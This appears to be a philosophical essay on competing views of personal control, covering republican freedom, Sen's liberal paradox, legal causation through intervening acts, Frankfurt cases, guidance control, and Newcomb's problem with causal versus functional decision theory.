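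Lovett and Pettit reply that most such groups are not yet able to do anything. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park past many houses. Any two residents could attack her together, though none could do it alone. Even if two of them wanted to, each would have to know that the other did too, and they would need a plan both could recognise, such as a time and place to meet. Strangers can't easily find out whether they want the same thing, because suggesting an attack to the wrong person is risky.

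Sometimes the conditions hold. Lovett and Pettit describe a black customer who enters a café full of white people in the early twentieth-century American South. All the white customers know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will back that person up, so they have power over him even if they leave him alone. This seems the right way to distinguish the two cafés.

Lovett and Pettit also accept that total protection is impossible. They ask for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Protections should therefore make interference as unlikely as possible even when a powerful person wants to interfere, however rarely that happens. In terms of the window, *o*(*p*, *w*) = *p* has to be very probable, rather than certain, for each *p* and each *w* taken separately.

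This differs from making it probable overall. Suppose the kindly master overrules the man on one night in a thousand. The manager would like to overrule him on one night in ten, but fear of dismissal stops her on 95 per cent of those nights. The man gets his way on 99.9 per cent of nights with the master and 99.5 per cent with the manager. But on nights when the helper wants something else, the man never gets his way with the master, and he gets it 95 per cent of the time with the manager.

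If control depended only on how often people get what they prefer, the man should choose the master, but Lovett and Pettit would favour the manager. The choice depends on what he is supposed to control. On most nights he has indirect control over the window with either helper, but with the master he has no control over whether this continues. Similarly, Sen is right that the disabled woman can go out tonight, and Pettit is right that the volunteers decide whether she can go out next week.

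### Preference or choice?

Sen's 1983 paper defended the liberal paradox, a theorem he had published in 1970. He illustrated the theorem with two men, one a prude and the other lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man have it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread.

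Suppose each man's preference settles whether he reads the book or nobody does. Then society should choose nobody reading it over the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it over nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. So whichever outcome society picks, it should have picked another. Sen concluded that no rule that works for every set of preferences can both give people even this much say over their private affairs and always respect preferences that everyone shares.

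List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, shows that republican freedom is formally very similar to the liberty in Sen's theorem and leads to a similar paradox. One way to avoid the paradox is to assume that people won't have such meddlesome preferences. List argues that republicans can't easily do this, presumably because they don't want people's freedom to depend on what anyone happens to prefer.

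Robert Nozick and several other critics thought that Sen had misdescribed liberty. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, agreed with them and argued that the 1983 defence fails. On the critics' account, liberty means being able to choose, whether or not people get what they prefer. If the prude reads the book as part of a deal with the lewd man, nobody has made him read it, so his liberty seems intact even though he would rather that nobody had read it.

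A defender of Sen can use Pettit's idea of preference here. On that idea, the prude's preference depends on how he is disposed to choose in his actual situation, and with the deal on offer he is disposed to read the book. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute either, because Sen points out that it holds on both accounts. If the men choose for themselves and make no deal, the prude doesn't read the book and the lewd man does, though both would prefer the reverse.

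The unconscious patient is a harder case for critics who think that liberty is only about choice. He can't choose anything, so on their account he has no more liberty with doctors who follow his wishes than with doctors who ignore them. Yet the first doctors clearly respect something that the others don't. Even if the critics don't call it liberty, his preference still affects what happens to him.

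But Sen's own example of fasting limits this view. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. Sen therefore distinguishes between choosing *x* from a set of options *S*, which he writes *x*/*S*, and choosing it from a smaller set *T*, which he writes *x*/*T*. He also describes a man who would read *The Times* if he could pick any newspaper, but might pick a different one if the government insisted on *The Times*.

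Suppose the unconscious patient always fasts on a certain holy day, and his nurses, knowing this, safely pause his feeding until the evening. He has gone without food because he would have chosen to. But he hasn't fasted, since he could not have eaten. If he values choosing to go without food, the nurses can't do that for him, however faithfully they follow his preference about food.

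## The view that you must make the decision yourself

On the third view, other people can give you the outcome you would have chosen, but they can never make the decision for you. Nurses can withhold food from an unconscious man on a day when he would have chosen to fast, but they can't fast for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines agency as the exercise of a capacity to act. The man exercises no such capacity while others work out what he wants, so he has not brought about the result, even if it is welcome.

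Pettit would answer that the man's preference does affect the result, since it is the reason the nurses hold back. But what people want can have effects without their acting on it. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man he is holding on a rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, though he never chooses to let go. Defenders of the third view think a preference has to lead to the outcome through the person's own decision.

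### Other people's decisions

If someone freely makes an informed decision, what follows seems to come from that decision, whatever others did earlier to invite it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated this as a principle in *Causation in the Law*. If one person creates a situation and another exploits it freely, deliberately and knowing the facts, the first person is normally not criminally responsible for the result, unless the two were acting together. Lawyers call the second person's act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act.

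*Causing trouble* (2007), a legal blog post, describes *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, a 2007 case in which the House of Lords, then England's highest court, relied on the principle. In 1996, Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque, who wanted something to make him sleep, and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The Lords held that the injection was Bosque's own act and that Kennedy had not caused it, because Bosque had a choice and knew what he was doing. They also overruled a decision against a man who had held a belt tight around someone's arm while that person injected himself.

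The Lords quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging you to do something, or telling you that you'll benefit from it, may make you much more likely to do it. But he said that this doesn't cause you to act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

People also use this rule outside the law. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, explains that Hart and Honoré traced the courts' principles to distinctions people draw in everyday life. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that recent psychological experiments support Hart and Honoré's principle about choice.

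If they are right, the principle should also apply to proxies. The investor's agent knew what she was buying when she chose the pump maker, and nobody forced her. If Kennedy didn't perform the injection by handing over a filled syringe, the investor hardly chose the pump maker by signing a power of attorney. He counts as the buyer because he authorised her, but his last decision was to appoint her.

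The Lords mentioned exceptions to this principle for the young, the vulnerable, and people who act under duress or because of deception or a mistake. A courier who delivers a poisoned cake he believes is harmless makes no informed decision to poison anyone, so the sender still counts as causing the poisoning.

A recent murder case tested how much a person must know for their decision to be informed. Peter Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a sedative. Prosecutors said Benjamin Field had given him the whisky, intending him to die. The trial judge told the jury that Field could have caused the death by giving Farquhar the drink, even if Farquhar agreed to drink it, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field in 2019, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021. The court compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water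 because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), a different Court of Appeal panel rejected the comparison. The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to look after him. He knew he was drinking whisky, and he often drank it. The judges added that if Field had secretly given him the sedative, the decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the drug would have made the whisky more dangerous. The jury had never had to decide whether he had done so.

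The court quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. In December 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. It held that a drinker's decision is not uninformed just because the supplier secretly wants the drink to kill. So in English law a decision can belong to the person who makes it even if somebody else hoped for it and helped bring it about.

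Proxies who only carry out orders are harder to account for. If the investor tells his agent to sell the shipping shares on Monday and she does, she acts freely and knowingly. But she and the investor are acting together, so Hart and Honoré's principle does not cover her. That seems right, because she makes no decision of her own about whether to sell.

Criminal lawyers are less willing to look past the person who carries out an order. Williams wrote that "principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help", using "principal" for the person who commits the crime. A boss who orders a killing is therefore an accomplice, however much control he has over the killer. Williams argued that if the boss counted as causing the killing, he would be a killer himself, and there would be no need for a separate category of accomplices.

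This is a good reason to hold hitmen responsible even when they follow orders. It doesn't show that the boss lacked control, since he decided who would die. The argument from intervening acts therefore works best when the proxy has discretion. Many proxies have some discretion, but not full discretion. If the investor had told his agent to sell when the price looked good, he would have decided to sell but left the choice of day to her.

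### Black and Jones

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Many philosophers had taken the opposite for granted. In his first example, a man called Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with terrible consequences unless he does it.

Frankfurt described three ways Jones might respond to a threat meant to make him do what he has already decided to do. A stubborn Jones would have stuck to any decision he had made, so the threat has no effect on him. A terrified Jones forgets his decision and acts purely from fear. A reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only on the reasons he already had. Frankfurt thought the reasonable Jones was just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A critic could object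 that this Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the punishment.

So Frankfurt replaced the threat with Black, who wants Jones to perform an action, A, but would rather not interfere unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Jones has made this choice many times, and his face has always twitched just before he decided on A and never before he decided on the alternative, B. If Black sees the twitch, he does nothing. Otherwise, he makes sure that Jones decides on A and does it. Frankfurt let readers choose whether Black would use a threat, a potion, hypnosis, direct interference with Jones's brain or some other method, as long as they agree that it would leave Jones unable to do anything else.

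Jones's face twitches. He decides on A for his own reasons and does it, and Black never moves.

Jones could not have avoided doing A, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt argues that Black could be removed without changing what Jones did or why, and that a fact that plays no part in explaining someone's action can't excuse it. In his view, the inability to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the *only* reason they acted as they did.

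The example helps the third view because Jones is the reverse of Sen's patient. Jones would have done A even if he had preferred B, so his action fails Pettit's test of content-independence. The patient passes the test, since the doctors would have treated him if he had wanted treatment. If having outcomes follow one's preferences were enough for agency, the patient would be more of an agent than Jones, which is very hard to believe, since only Jones did anything.

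A defender of Sen can accept all of this and still say that Jones lacked control. Frankfurt wrote of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." The only thing up to him is whether he does it on his own or because of Black. It seems best to say that Jones did A and is responsible for doing it, but had no control over whether he would do A or B. If so, the example supports the claim that agency requires making the decision, but gives much less support to the claim that control over an outcome requires it.

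### When Black steps in

Now suppose there is no twitch, and Jones is about to decide on B. Black activates a device in Jones's brain, and Jones does A. An onlooker would see the same movements and result. But A now happens because Black wanted it, and Jones's reasons for preferring B have no effect on what he does. Frankfurt's defenders describe Jones in this version as Black's puppet.

But Black's method matters. If Black threatens Jones and Jones gives in, Jones still does A for a reason, even though Black supplied it. Jones has an excuse because he acted only to escape the threat. If Black uses the device instead, it is doubtful that Jones acts at all. Gentler ways of changing someone's mind raise the separate problem of manipulation.

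Suppose instead that Black means well. Jones faints before he can decide whether to sign a letter. Black knows that Jones would have signed, so he guides Jones's limp hand across the page. If Jones had been against signing, Black would have left the letter unsigned. The result follows Jones's preference, but Jones hasn't signed anything, and Black's good intentions don't make the movement of the hand something Jones did.

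### What the twitch assumes

The main reply to Frankfurt concerns the twitch. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet all raised versions of the dilemma about how Black can be certain what Jones will decide. Unless the twitch guarantees the decision, Jones could still decide on B after his face has twitched. Frankfurt had noted that nothing earlier needs to determine the twitch itself, but that doesn't answer the critics, who are asking whether the twitch guarantees the decision.

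The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes several attempts to rebuild the example. In one, by Derk Pereboom, a man called Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him first. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and even if one did, he might cheat anyway. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe cheat as soon as it detected the moral reason. No such reason occurs to him, and he decides to cheat.

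Pereboom's device responds to a sign that Joe *might* decide not to cheat, whereas Black looked for a sign that Jones *would* decide on A. Nothing guarantees in advance that Joe will cheat on his own, because the moral reason could occur to him at any moment before he decides. But he can't decide against cheating, because he would first have to think of that reason, and the thought would trigger the device.

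Mele and David Robb removed the sign. In their version, Black has started a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that moment. Critics suspect that if Black has blocked every other decision, he has in effect caused this one.

Other critics say that Jones does have an alternative, because he could have failed to do A *on his own*. Philosophers call such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". Fischer objects that Jones does nothing in this alternative, since Black takes over, so it can't explain why Jones is responsible. The flicker does seem too small to explain responsibility, but it captures what defenders of the third view care about, whether the decision was Jones's own.

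The third view doesn't depend on who wins this argument. Kane and his allies agree that a person must make a decision for it to be theirs, and add that the person must also have been able to decide differently.

### Steering without being able to turn

John Martin Fischer agrees with Frankfurt about Jones. In his 1982 paper *Responsibility and Control*, he argued that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can also agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. He later distinguished two kinds of control. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), he imagines driving a car that works properly and turning it to the right. He has guidance control because he actually steers the car, and regulative control because he could have steered it to the left.

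During a driving lesson, Sally steers a car with dual controls to the right. If she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car to the right himself. Sally therefore has guidance control without regulative control. *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (Fischer, 1999) says that a person like this controls her behaviour without having control *over* it, and argues that guidance control is the kind of control that responsibility requires.

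Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out what guidance control involves. They look at the process that actually produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and call it a mechanism. It has to meet two conditions:

- The mechanism is the person's own, which means that they have come to see themselves as the agent of what it leads them to do.
- The mechanism responds to reasons. It recognises reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and in at least some situations where there was a good enough reason to do otherwise, it would lead the person to do otherwise.

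Jones meets both conditions when Black doesn't intervene. He deliberates as he always does, and the same deliberation would have led him to decide on B if he'd had a much better reason to do B. Black would then have stopped him, but only by replacing Jones's deliberation with a different mechanism. When Black does use the device, the action comes from a mechanism that isn't Jones's own and doesn't respond to his reasons.

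Guidance control therefore also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Pettit asks whether the outcome would have changed if the person's preference had been different, while Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the person's own thinking would have led to a different action if the reasons had been different.

The ownership condition causes trouble when a proxy is involved. The proxy who chose the pump maker was responding to reasons. If people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the agent of what it produces, perhaps the investor made her judgment his own when he signed the power of attorney. Fischer and Ravizza presumably had in mind processes within one person. A defender of the third view can add that the proxy responds to the reasons *she* sees. If the investor learned something alarming about pumps, her deliberation wouldn't change until he told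 her.

Guidance control is also relevant to principals who let a proxy carry on. Fischer describes John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Alison McIntyre describes a forest ranger who decides not to start a controlled fire that would stop a larger one. If he had seriously considered starting it, a neurologist would have made him decide against it. McIntyre holds the ranger responsible for the damage, because he would have stopped the larger fire if he had decided to and tried.

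Suppose the investor hears on Tuesday that his agent will buy more pump shares on Wednesday, and decides not to object. If he has no way to reach her, he is like John, because the purchase will go ahead whatever he decides. If he sleeps through Tuesday instead, he hasn't even decided not to object.

### What choosing adds

T. M. Scanlon's account of the value of choice explains why many people would refuse to let someone else make all their choices, even if that person could reliably guess what they prefer. Choosing is often useful because people tend to know what they will like, but Scanlon argued that having a choice can be valuable even when somebody else would choose as well or better. A present means something partly because the giver picked it. Adults who aren't allowed to make decisions that other adults make for themselves may reasonably feel that others consider them incompetent.

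Suppose a husband's assistant buys the necklace he would have chosen for his wife, and buys it because he would have chosen it. His wife would probably be disappointed to find out, even though the necklace is the same, and she wouldn't be mistaken to feel that way.

Choosing for oneself also includes being free to choose badly. Lillehammer (2012), in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person*, points out that this freedom looks different to other people than it does to the person choosing. A friend who thinks you are wasting money on expensive toothpaste can try to talk you out of it, but respects your autonomy by not stopping you. You are thinking about getting decent toothpaste, not about your autonomy.

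People may value choosing in itself even though they hardly notice it, since they often fail to notice something they value until they lose it. A better objection to the view that you must make the decision yourself is that the value of choosing varies so much. Someone with a serious infection is usually glad to let a doctor choose the drug, and Lillehammer notes that a person who has frequent panic attacks may hand over many decisions while still placing a high value on autonomy.

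The argument also has a gap, because it shows that people can lose something when others choose for them, but not that what they lose is control. The husband did not choose the necklace himself, and Sugden and others take liberty to be about choosing. But his preference still determined which necklace his wife received, so he kept what Pettit calls indirect control.

### The patient who cannot decide

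The doctors who withhold treatment from Sen's unconscious patient act freely and know what they are doing. Their act would be an intervening act if the patient had done something earlier for it to interrupt, but having a preference isn't doing something. If he signed a refusal last year, the doctors are carrying out his decision, which makes them more like the agent who sells on Monday because the investor told her to.

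The signature therefore matters much more on the third view than it does for Sen or Pettit. For them, a written refusal is mainly good evidence of what the patient prefers, and it helps to protect that preference. Lillehammer finds the third view in common defences of advance directives, the documents in which people say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. According to these defences, doctors should follow a directive because the patient was governing himself when he made it.

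The patient doesn't have guidance control either, because he isn't deliberating and so has no mechanism at work that could respond to reasons. He has also lost whatever value there was in choosing, but his illness caused that loss. Doctors who follow his wishes treat his judgment as the one that counts, so they don't treat him as incompetent in the insulting sense.

If the doctors' compliance is not an exercise of his agency, defenders of the third view must describe it another way, most naturally as the doctors' own act, done out of respect for him. Lillehammer's account of self-governance fits this answer because it requires people to actually reflect, endorse options and carry out plans, not just be able to. The doctors can respect a man who governed himself in the past even if he is not governing himself now.

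This works well when the patient has written a directive. If he never thought about the treatment, it is harder to say what the doctors are respecting. They can only infer what he would have said from his choices about other things. If respect requires them to do what he would have chosen, because he would have chosen it, then respect requires everything Pettit requires for indirect control except protection against the doctors changing their minds.

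The two sides would still disagree about what he has done. Suppose he dies for lack of the treatment. If he signed a refusal, his family can truthfully say that he refused it. Otherwise, they can say only that he would have refused it and that the doctors acted on that. The third view is right about this difference. But this doesn't mean he had no influence over how he died, because the doctors would have treated him if he had wanted to live at any cost.

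## The view that you control whatever repeats or predicts your reasoning

Doctors who try to do what an unconscious man would have chosen must first work out what his answer would be. On the third view, the doctors do the thinking and make the decision. Defenders of the fourth view agree that control comes from deciding, but they think a person's decision can settle what happens even where the person never goes. On their view, if someone else copies or predicts the person's reasoning, the person also controls the conclusion they reach, even if they reached it years ago.

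That is a surprising claim, and most of the arguments about it concern a puzzle with two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Ann stands in front of a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday a predictor studied her and predicted her choice. If he predicted that she would take only the closed box, he put $1,000,000 in it. If he predicted that she would take both, he left it empty. Nobody can now change what is in the closed box. Ann knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

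| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ann takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Ann treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor is right, and assume it is the same whatever she chooses. On average, the closed box alone then brings her *q* × 1,000,000 dollars. Both boxes bring her (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000, which comes to (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. So taking one box has the higher expected value when

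*q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

or *q* > 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin. If he is right nine times in ten, one box is worth $900,000 on average and both are worth $101,000. People who choose in this way follow evidential decision theory, which tells them to do whatever they would be happiest to learn they had done.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one. Most people took one when psychologists staged a small-stakes version with a supposedly more accurate predictor.

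Neal also points out that the calculation works only if *q* still applies to Ann given everything she knows about herself. In one story he discusses, a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. So she can work out before she chooses that the closed box is empty, and she may as well take the $1,000.

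The argument for taking both boxes needs no probabilities. The closed box is already full or already empty, and nothing Ann does now will change that. If it is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the closed one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the closed one. She is $1,000 better off with both boxes in either case. Suppose a friend of hers can see into the closed box but isn't allowed to speak. Ann knows he would advise her to take both, whatever he sees, and it would be odd to reject advice that she knows a better-informed friend would give her.

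People who take one box do usually leave richer. Defenders of taking both reply that the predictor gave those people better options. The people who took one box could have had $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000, while those who took both mostly had a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and took the $1,000.

This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, according to which people should choose the act that will cause the best results. Its defenders often compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Someone there who gives up smoking may feel relieved, since people without the lesion seldom smoke, but she has given up a pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer. David Lewis called choosing for the sake of good news "managing the news", and leaving the $1,000 in its box in Newcomb's problem looks like the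 same mistake.

### Two programs in two rooms

The argument for taking both boxes is much harder to accept when a copy of the chooser replaces the predictor. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a woman and her "psychological twin", who reasons exactly as she does. They sit in separate rooms, can't communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

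A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice won't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, and they leave with $1,000 each. Lewis showed that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

Since 2021, defenders of the fourth view have also used a starker version with software. Someone copies a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and runs the two copies in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. If you were one of the copies and wanted the words "good morning" on the other whiteboard, you would only have to write them on your own, even if the rooms were light years apart. You would fail to make the two boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do it.

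You and your copy then face the twins' choice. The causal theorist compares mutual cooperation with an outcome that can't happen, in which you defect and your copy cooperates. You will either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000, and which one seems to be up to you. Defenders of this view conclude that people can control things they do not cause.

Proponents of this view extend it to the past. Suppose someone made the copies on Monday and you choose on Friday. A third copy has sat untouched in storage since Monday. If someone runs it with your Friday inputs, it will choose what you chose. Compatibilists, who think that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they will do, can say that on Friday you settled what Monday's program was always going to choose, even though you changed nothing that happened on Monday.

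The copies needn't be perfect. If one had a red hat and the other a blue one, they would probably still make the same choice. They would be more likely to choose differently if a light showed one copy that the other had already chosen, because that copy might start to reason that the other's choice was settled.

Causal theorists object that the twins are in the same position, so if you control your copy, your copy also controls you by the same argument. Control isn't usually mutual. Sen's patient guides the doctors who follow his wishes, but they don't guide him.

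*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives the fourth view an answer. You control your own decision procedure, which is also your twin's, so it is better to say that one procedure settles what you both do than that either of you controls the other. Similarly, two clerks who apply the same tax rule to the same return will reach the same figure without either telling the other what to write.

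The clerks also show how little two people need to share. They will agree about the tax but doodle different animals in the margin. Similarly, a predictor might be very good at foreseeing which boxes Ann will take but have no idea what she would draw on a whiteboard.

This answers the objection, but if the procedure has control, Ann has it only to the extent that the procedure is hers. A clerk who applies a tax rule, for example, hardly chooses the figure. The view is most convincing when the other party repeats most of a person's own deliberation, as the copied program does, and least convincing when the two only share a rule that anyone might use.

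### Dependence through shared reasoning

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 if people type in 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other. They agree because both compute the same function, which has only one answer for those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If one calculator is unreliable, the connection is weaker but still exists.

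On their theory, functional decision theory, a person who decides is also computing a function from beliefs and goals to an action. Ann should therefore ask which output of that function would be best, given everything that depends on it. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), evidential theorists pick the most auspicious action, causal theorists pick the action with the best effects, and functional theorists pick the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". Levinstein and Soares sum up the functional approach with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

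In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of Ann's reasoning, which is in effect her twin. When she imagines deciding to take both boxes, she must imagine the model deciding the same, which would leave the opaque box empty. So she takes only the opaque box. But a functional decision theorist will smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't model anybody's reasoning.

Yudkowsky argues that causal theorists should also see a difference between the two cases. Suppose a causal theorist can bind herself to taking one box before the predictor has begun. She will do so, because this would cause him to fill the box. But she will refuse an offer to bind herself never to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health.

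Functional theorists don't claim control over everything that correlates with their choices. Levinstein and Soares imagine a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential theorist pays. A functional theorist keeps her money, because her reasoning may affect whether she gets such letters but has no effect on termites.

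The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case that is awkward for causal theorists. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the predicted city. Death is never wrong about such choices, but he can't predict the toss of a truly random coin, which the man can buy for $1 and use to choose between the cities. Buying and using the coin would give the man an even chance of surviving instead of certain death.

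Suppose he values his life at $1,000, and going to either city is free. If he is a causal theorist, he takes Death's location as fixed, so he concludes that one of the two cities must give him at least an even chance of survival, worth $500 or more. The coin is worth $500 minus its $1 price, so he doesn't buy it, picks a city himself and dies. Levinstein and Soares think he should obviously buy the coin, and it is hard to disagree. Someone who ignores the connection between his reasoning and a good predictor's can reject the only option that would help him.

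### What causal theorists say about the past

Causal theorists can still deny that any of this is control. Ann's state of mind when the predictor studied her yesterday caused both his prediction and her choice today. Her choice and the contents of the box are correlated because they share a cause, as smoking and cancer do in the lesion case. On this account, Ann learns from her choice what sort of person she was yesterday, but the choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

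A defender of the fourth view can answer that this common cause is unusual because the predictor learned from it how Ann's reasoning would go. Nesov argues in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* that simulating someone's behaviour doesn't change who decides it. He compares the simulation to a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine code that looks nothing like it. The code's behaviour still depends on what the text meant, even if somebody has deleted the text. Likewise, however well a machine simulates Ann, the simulation only reveals what she decides.

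Readers of Nesov's essay objected that anyone who can predict how a person responds, and can choose what the person sees and hears, can determine what the person does. Likewise, someone can boil water without directing each molecule. Nesov replied that a person whom others manipulate that strongly is no longer really present. That seems hasty, since a diner who orders the fish because a waiter praised it is still present. But the objection doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills a box and leaves Ann to think for herself.

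A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what it means to suppose that the procedure had given a different result. If Ann's procedure is a fixed function that leads her to take one box, asking what would have happened if it had led her to take both is like asking what would have happened if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that a world with different arithmetic would also have different laws of nature, so Ann can't learn anything about the boxes by imagining it. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, counts this problem among functional decision theory's main challenges.

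MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical thing computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of positive answers and leaves it off negative ones. It might compute the negative of each sum, or it might compute the sum and display it for people who use the minus sign for positive numbers. This ambiguity matters less for Newcomb's predictor. He fills the box when his model of Ann comes out one way and leaves it empty when it comes out the other, which largely settles how to read the model.

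MacAskill's strongest objection is a case in which you choose between two boxes and can see what is in each. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated your choice long ago, and she would have put no bomb in the left box if she had predicted you would take it. She wrote in a note that she predicted you would take the right box. On MacAskill's reading, functional theorists must tell you to take the left box, because if your decision procedure chose left, the simulation would have chosen left too and there would be no bomb.

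A defender of this view can say that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. That is a good reason to become such a person before the predictor makes its prediction. But when you can see the bomb, it is very hard to believe that you control whether it is there.

The case also casts doubt on Ann's supposed control over the closed box, because that control seems to last only as long as she doesn't know what is in it. The man who can dismiss his manager can watch her close his window and still have her open it again. But if Ann looked into the closed box and saw the money, nothing she decided could make it disappear.

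### Predicting through reasons and through other signs

Levinstein and Soares accept that choosers have no control over some accurate predictions of their choices. Suppose 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and a predictor goes only by eye colour. A functional decision theorist with blue eyes will take both boxes, because the prediction didn't depend on her reasoning.

MacAskill turns this into an objection. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only whether Ann is Scottish or English. He thinks most ways of predicting her would be closer to this than to running her reasoning. If so, functional theorists should usually take both boxes, although the appeal of taking one was a large part of the case for their theory. The objection is fair as a point about the theory's appeal, but it doesn't show that the theorists are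 wrong about what Ann controls, as comparing two predictors with the same record makes clear.

The first predictor asks only what Ann had for breakfast. Half of all people eat porridge and half eat toast. He has found that 90 per cent of porridge eaters take one box and 90 per cent of toast eaters take both, so he puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only for people who had porridge. His predictions are right nine times in ten. Ann had porridge, so the closed box contains the money whether she thinks for an hour or tosses a coin. If the argument for taking both boxes persuades her, she leaves with $1,001,000 and his prediction is wrong. If she had eaten toast, the closed box would have been empty however she reasoned.

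The second predictor is an old friend who works through the problem as Ann would. He remembers that she distrusts clever arguments that leave people poor, and concludes that she will choose one box. He is also right nine times in ten, because he sometimes loses track of her reasoning. If Ann found the argument for both boxes convincing, he would probably have reached the same conclusion and left the box empty. With this predictor, reasoning that leads to one box earns $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for reasoning that leads to both.

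If Ann doesn't know how the predictor works, her choice may be equally good evidence about either prediction. But only the friend's prediction would have been different if Ann had reasoned differently.

Even then, the prediction depends only on the reasoning he managed to follow. If Ann thinks of a new argument this morning that he couldn't have foreseen, and changes her mind because of it, the box stays as he left it.

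### How much of the prediction depends on the person

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) offers a way to measure the difference. In his model, a prediction can depend on background facts such as age, sex and education, and on how the person decides, which might show in eye movements, body language or brain activity. He asks what would happen if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow one decision theory or another before the predictor examined them.

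Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large one, and *Δ* the amount by which following causal rather than evidential theory raises the chance that the predictor expects people to take both boxes. Causal theorists always collect the extra *x*, but on average they lose *zΔ* because more of their closed boxes are empty. They do better only if

*Δ* < *x*/*z*,

which is 0.001 for the usual sums. With the breakfast predictor, *Δ* is zero, provided that learning decision theory doesn't change what people eat. With the friend, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and people who take one box are ahead by $800,000 − $1,000 = $799,000.

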